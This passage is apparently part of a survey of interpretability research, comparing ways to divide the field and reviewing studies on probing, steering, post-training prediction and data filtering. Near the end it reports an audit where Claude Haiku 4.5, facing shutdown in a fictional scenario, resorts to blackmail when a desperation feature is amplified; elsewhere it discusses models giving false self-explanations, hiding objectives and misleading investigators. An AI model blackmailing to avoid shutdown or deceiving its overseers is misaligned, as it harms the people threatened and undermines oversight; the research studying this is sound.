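In research on induction heads and emergent misalignment, as elsewhere in NLP, an answer to one of the three questions has often changed the answer to another. Other researchers divide the subject differently, and comparing their divisions with this one shows what the three aims cover and leave out.

### Other ways to divide the field

In 1963, the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues adapted them to machines in 2019, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) restated them for interpretability:

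| Topic | Question about an animal | Question about an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What inside the animal causes the behaviour? | What inside the model causes the behaviour? |
| Development | How does the behaviour develop during the animal's life? | How do the training data, training methods and architecture produce the behaviour? |
| Evolution | Through what historical stages did the behaviour evolve? | What market forces and other trends shaped the dominant kinds of model? |
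| Function | What is the behaviour for? | What purpose does the model serve, and why do people select some of its features over others? |

Of Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour, mechanism and development match the mechanistic and developmental aims. Evolution has no counterpart, since a model's weights and checkpoints cannot show why the industry settled on transformers. Function differs from the pragmatic aim, despite the resemblance, because it concerns what a model's behaviour is for, whereas the pragmatic aim concerns what an explanation of that behaviour is for. A biologist, for example, might know exactly what a bird's song is for and have no practical use for the knowledge.

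The pragmatic aim is therefore partly a standard of success. He and colleagues use it this way when they argue that AI is an applied engineering discipline, so the best measure of understanding is an improved ability to fix existing systems or train better ones. A researcher can ask a purely mechanistic question and still judge the answer by that standard. The pragmatic aim becomes a separate research question when it determines what people study, as when Google DeepMind's team chooses a proxy task before a method.

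Mechanistic researchers can also use Tinbergen's question about function to decide what to look for. McCoy and colleagues (2023), whose work He and colleagues discuss, explain language models' behaviour by the task of predicting the next word. If a model decodes a simple cipher, McCoy and colleagues would first ask which outputs are probable given the training text. Someone who began by searching for an abstract cipher-decoding circuit might be looking for something the model doesn't have.

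*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) classifies methods by when they are applied. Intrinsic methods make a model easier to interpret before training begins, developmental methods study it during training, and post-hoc methods examine the finished model. This division is clear, but it does not group studies by aim. The work on weight-sparse transformers is intrinsic and the indirect-object circuit study is post-hoc, although both teams wanted to know how a model computes its output. Google's misuse probes are post-hoc like the circuit study, but their developers mainly wanted a good detector.

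Barez and colleagues rate each of their six orientations, or research programmes:

| Orientation | Goal | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to a deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety measures that don't need complete understanding | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explaining how mechanisms and abilities form | Long | Low | Unknown |
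| Across time | Predicting and controlling behaviour through training | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Large-scale discovery by automated pipelines | Short | Medium | Low |

In ambitious interpretability, only a complete answer to the mechanistic question counts as success. The developmental and across-time orientations both concern how training produces behaviour. They differ mainly in their standard of success, which is a rigorous explanation for developmental work and accurate forecasts and effective interventions for across-time work. Barez and colleagues stress that these programmes can overlap. For example, a simple probe that gives early warning during training would be both pragmatic and across time.

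The ratings are the survey's own judgements. The "high" for ambitious interpretability describes how well a complete understanding of a model would hold up if the model tried to mislead its investigators, but nobody has a complete understanding of a large model. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the current results come mostly from small, controlled settings. A partial circuit analysis could miss deception just as a probe could.

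### Self-explanation and automation

The introspective and automated orientations fall outside the three aims. Introspective interpretability uses a model to explain itself. Its supporters hope that models can access information about their own workings that outsiders would find hard to recover. It is also the easiest kind of interpretability to use, because anyone with a chat window can ask a model why it gave an answer.

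The answer may be false, though. A model that has memorised a fact may describe a chain of reasoning that it never went through, because training rewards answers that sound helpful. It may also give contradictory accounts when people rephrase the question, and a misaligned model might lie. Barez and colleagues recommend checking such reports by intervention. If a model says a piece of information drove its decision, replacing that information in its activations should change the decision. Training can also help. Models that researchers trained to disclose hidden objectives reported them with high accuracy. But a model's denial can't establish that it has no hidden objective.

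Automated interpretability uses other models to do researchers' work, such as writing descriptions of features and testing them on new text. This makes it possible to label millions of features, but a model that describes one kind of feature incorrectly may repeat the mistake across the whole set.

Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of the descriptions, perhaps 5%. Suppose a pipeline labels a million features and gets 2% of them wrong. A 5% sample would contain about 1,000 of the 20,000 wrong labels. That is enough to estimate the error rate, but about 19,000 wrong labels would remain, and the sample would not show where they are.

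Self-explanation and automation are better understood as methods than as additional aims, because each can serve any of the three. A model's account of its own reasoning might suggest a mechanism, and an automated pipeline might label features at every checkpoint. The threefold division does leave out where an explanation comes from, which affects how much checking the explanation needs.

### A mechanism gives development something to measure

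Researchers can track how a particular structure forms only if they know how to recognise it. The progress measures for grokking, for instance, depended on knowing the algorithm the trained network had learned.

Emergent misalignment is a case with more practical importance. Barez and colleagues report that internal features associated with it could sometimes detect misalignment before behavioural evaluations did. Someone who knew only that fine-tuned models misbehave would have had to wait for the misbehaviour. Because the features worked only sometimes, a developer who relied on them alone would miss the other cases. Any error in the mechanistic account would also carry over to a measure based on it.

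Developmental research depends only partly on mechanistic research. Researchers used the local learning coefficient to find stages in a small transformer's training without specifying a circuit in advance, but this measure did not show what the model was learning at each stage. Knowing the mechanism makes a developmental curve much easier to interpret.

### Development tests a mechanism

Evidence from training can also distinguish between explanations that fit a finished model equally well, as in the experiment that suppressed syntactic attention in BERT. Training data alone can sometimes cast doubt on an explanation. Razeghi and colleagues (2022), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that a model's few-shot performance on numerical reasoning depends strongly on how often the relevant terms occur in its pretraining data. A model that had learned a general procedure for arithmetic should do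 about as well with rare numbers as with common ones.

This result is evidence against the simplest version of the general-procedure explanation, but it does not show how the model produces its answers. The model might recall particular sums, or it might apply a general procedure to poor representations of rare numbers. Researchers would need to look inside the model to tell which, so the developmental evidence leads to a new mechanistic question.

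In a 2018 computer vision study, Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the texture of an elephant. The classifiers relied more on texture than on shape. According to He and colleagues, later work suggested that this bias may come from the training data rather than from the classifiers' architecture, which could also favor texture because it applies small filters to local patches of an image. A researcher who studied only one finished classifier could find its texture detectors, but could not tell whether the training data or the architecture had caused the bias.

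The distinction matters in practice because developers would need a different kind of network if the architecture were responsible, whereas a bias from the data calls for different training. Geirhos et al. had already proposed a training method that reduced the bias. He et al. (2024) make a similar point about induction heads. They argue that engineers who know the heads account for much in-context learning still don't know how to build another system that uses the same algorithm, unless they also know why the heads form. Researchers have since explained much about why the heads form suddenly in small models.

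### Practical tests expose false explanations

Sometimes an explanation looks convincing only because of how researchers analysed the model. Orgad and colleagues argue that practical applications guard against this, because an insight that guides a successful action is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. Tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on detection and unlearning were useful for this reason, even though the results were disappointing.

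Even a simple test of performance can correct an impression from a model's internals, as research on grammar shows. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformer language models. Of the 147 that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, and the success rate was similar for different kinds of grammar. The models' performance varied much more. On BLiMP's sentence pairs, the median scores for agreement were all above 85%, but they were below 75% for several areas where grammar interacts with meaning, including quantifiers and the rules for words such as "ever".

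If successful probing meant that a model had mastered a piece of grammar, the probing results should have shown these differences too. Graichen and colleagues conclude that successful probing does not reliably measure how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them. Publication bias may explain part of the high success rate, because researchers are more likely to publish a probe that works.

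However, a practical test can fail even when the explanation is correct. He et al. note that a fix may fail because the model repairs itself when someone alters a component, or because it uses a different mechanism on other inputs. Another model may also do the same task differently. A practical failure therefore shows that the researchers' account is missing something, and they need further experiments to find out what.

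### A mechanism can predict which interventions work

Researchers usually rely on labels to choose features for steering. A label describes the text that activates a feature and the output tokens the feature promotes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a case in which labels were not enough to make this choice. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two features related to "green" became active. They responded to similar passages and promoted similar words, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect on the answer.

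The two features influenced different later features. The one that affected the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours. This suggested that suppressing the hex feature should affect the answer if the question called for a code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

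They then tested whether such connections help in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changed the model's answer when they suppressed it. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 different information about the features and had it rank them from most to least likely to work. If the right feature came in place $r$ among $n$ candidates, the score was

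$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}.$$

With five candidates, first place scores 0, second place scores 0.25 and last place scores 1. Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
| Passages and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

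Information about connections helped more than information about output tokens, but even the best score is much closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. Ten groups are also a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. With three to five candidates, a researcher could steer with each one and see what happens. Predictions would save more effort with hundreds of candidates, or when each test takes a lot of work.

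The team also used connections between features in a safety audit. In a fictional scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that someone is about to shut it down and finds evidence of that person's affair. It generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one was connected to features that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, and strengthening any of the others had no effect. The team could therefore use a partial account of the mechanism to identify the feature an auditor should watch, although a single scenario can't show how often this would work.

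### Work that serves two aims at once

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) combined the developmental and pragmatic aims. They wanted to predict what a model would learn from a set of training data, and then to change what it would learn. They studied preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Developers train a model to make the preferred answers more likely, but these may differ from the rejected ones in ways nobody intended to reward. For instance, if the preferred answers contain more emojis, the model may learn to use emojis.

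The researchers worked with Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, a public dataset. They used an SAE to find groups of features that were more active on preferred answers than on rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen these features. They then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. Across the dataset as a whole, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how the features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). For changes specific to one type of prompt, $R^2$ was 0.58. Many of these prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data, so training may have had little effect on them.

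The analysis also showed that Dolci contains examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. After training on the preference data, the model scored lower on safety and, as the analysis had predicted, became more sycophantic about speculative physics. These behavioural checks are important because the high $R^2$ is not fully independent evidence. The researchers used the same SAE to make the predictions and to measure the outcome, with prompts from the same dataset.

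To change what the model learned, they tried removing examples or individual tokens, steering the model during training, and adding a prompt that asked for the unwanted trait. The prompt gives the model a local reason for the trait, so it has less need to adopt the trait in general. They also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda s(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the original reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $s$ measures how strongly the answer shows the trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally helpful, but one has emojis and earns a reward of 3 while the other earns 2. If $s$ is 1 for the answer with emojis and 0 for the other, a $\lambda$ of 1 makes their rewards equal, and the model no longer gains by using emojis.

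In a controlled test, Bhalla and colleagues altered 5% of the training data to teach traits such as overconfidence, cheerfulness and a habit of mentioning goblins. The interventions substantially reduced these traits, but removing tokens worked less well for traits like cheerfulness that aren't tied to particular words. Removing tokens worked much better on excessive formatting, where it and the reward penalty were the most consistent methods.

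The prompting method does not need access to activations, and it was among those that worked more consistently in the controlled test. So the distinctive contribution of interpretability may be finding out what to suppress, with simpler methods often good enough to suppress it. The evidence comes from one model and one main dataset, but the design suits this purpose because training itself tests each prediction.

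Filtering pretraining data can also serve both aims. Developers remove text about a dangerous subject and train a model on the rest. If the model then lacks the dangerous knowledge, this is causal evidence about where the knowledge came from, and the model is safer. Barez and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues (2026) and Rathi and Radford (2026) as evidence that filtering can keep models from acquiring hazardous information. Filtering also substantially increased the fine-tuning needed to restore the information.

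Filtering is useful when nobody understands the model's mechanism, because it doesn't require that understanding. But it has to happen before or during pretraining, so it can't help with a model that already exists, and a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous text that someone puts in the prompt. A related method, gradient routing, restricts which parts of a network learn certain information so that developers can remove or control it more easily later. It also makes the mechanistic question easier to answer, since the developers have chosen in advance where the information will be.

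### How NLP divides its effort

The review by Graichen and colleagues gives some idea of how much attention each question gets in one part of NLP. They classified 140 of the 337 studies they reviewed as mechanistic, using a broad definition that covers any investigation of a model's internal dynamics. They sorted these 140 using the stages of training described by Bereska and Gavves. Post-hoc studies of finished models were clearly the most common, although a fair number of papers followed models during training. The reviewers want more work on how syntactic knowledge emerges.

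Far fewer studies would meet a narrow definition of "mechanistic". Only 19% used interventional methods, so most of the evidence can't show whether a model relies on what researchers found inside it. Of the 140 mechanistic papers, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. But the reviewers could not yet combine these findings into an account of how models process syntax, because there were too few comparable studies for each method and grammatical phenomenon.

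The findings also come mostly from a few models and one language. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and 69% of the papers tested only English. But researchers respond to criticism of their methods. After an influential critique of probing, the number of probing studies of BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023.

These figures cover research on syntax up to July 2025 and may differ for other topics. The review also excluded blog posts, where the safety-focused community published much of its work, so it probably understates that community's contribution.

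Evidence about practical use is more limited. The 2024 citation study by Mosbach and colleagues found mostly conceptual influence. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This figure is hard to extend to the whole field. The workshop's theme presumably attracted unusually practical papers, which would make the figure too low for interpretability in general, but counting a paper when only one reviewer objected could make it too high.

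Orgad and colleagues blame incentives for part of the problem. Conferences accept papers for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Applied machine learning has benchmarks that quickly show whether a new method is better, but interpretability has few agreed benchmarks.

BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for its October 2026 workshop shows what the organisers want to encourage. Its 16 topics include reverse-engineering models, evaluating steering techniques, and turning insights into practical solutions, so the mechanistic and pragmatic aims are both covered. None is explicitly about training dynamics, so developmental work has to fit under other topics, such as memorisation, though the list is not exhaustive.

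The workshop also has a special track for papers that reproduce established results. It encourages authors to use random baselines, report effect sizes, and test new models and datasets. One reason the organisers give is that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The track rewards work that all three aims depend on but that is usually hard to publish.

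In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno describe a workshop programme for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which they designed around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. More than 600 people attended the previous workshop in 2025. Both sides of the debate mostly study finished models, so how models develop during training is again not the main subject.

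### Who can ask which question

Access to models explains some of this imbalance. People who can only chat with a model can test how it responds to different prompts and ask it to explain itself, but they can't probe its activations or remove a component. People who have the final weights can investigate mechanisms and test steering, but developmental questions usually also require checkpoints or new training runs.

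Orgad and colleagues point out that people often justify interpretability by citing the dangers of the most powerful models, but most methods require weights and activations, which the companies that own those models often keep private. Even with open weights, the methods require specialised software and detailed knowledge of model internals, so people outside the field tend to choose simpler alternatives.

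Access to training data matters too. Bhalla and colleagues could test their predictions because the Llama 3.1 8B weights and the Dolci data were public. Nobody outside the leading companies could run the same experiment on the private preference data behind a commercial assistant.

The companies can ask all three questions about their own models, but the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards research with practical uses in the near future. If a developmental question about a leading model has no such use, the people able to answer it may have little reason to try. Outsiders also cannot easily check what the companies publish. For example, Anthropic's experiment on desperation and blackmail required access to the internal features of Claude Haiku 4.5, so other researchers could test the idea on an open model but could not repeat the experiment.
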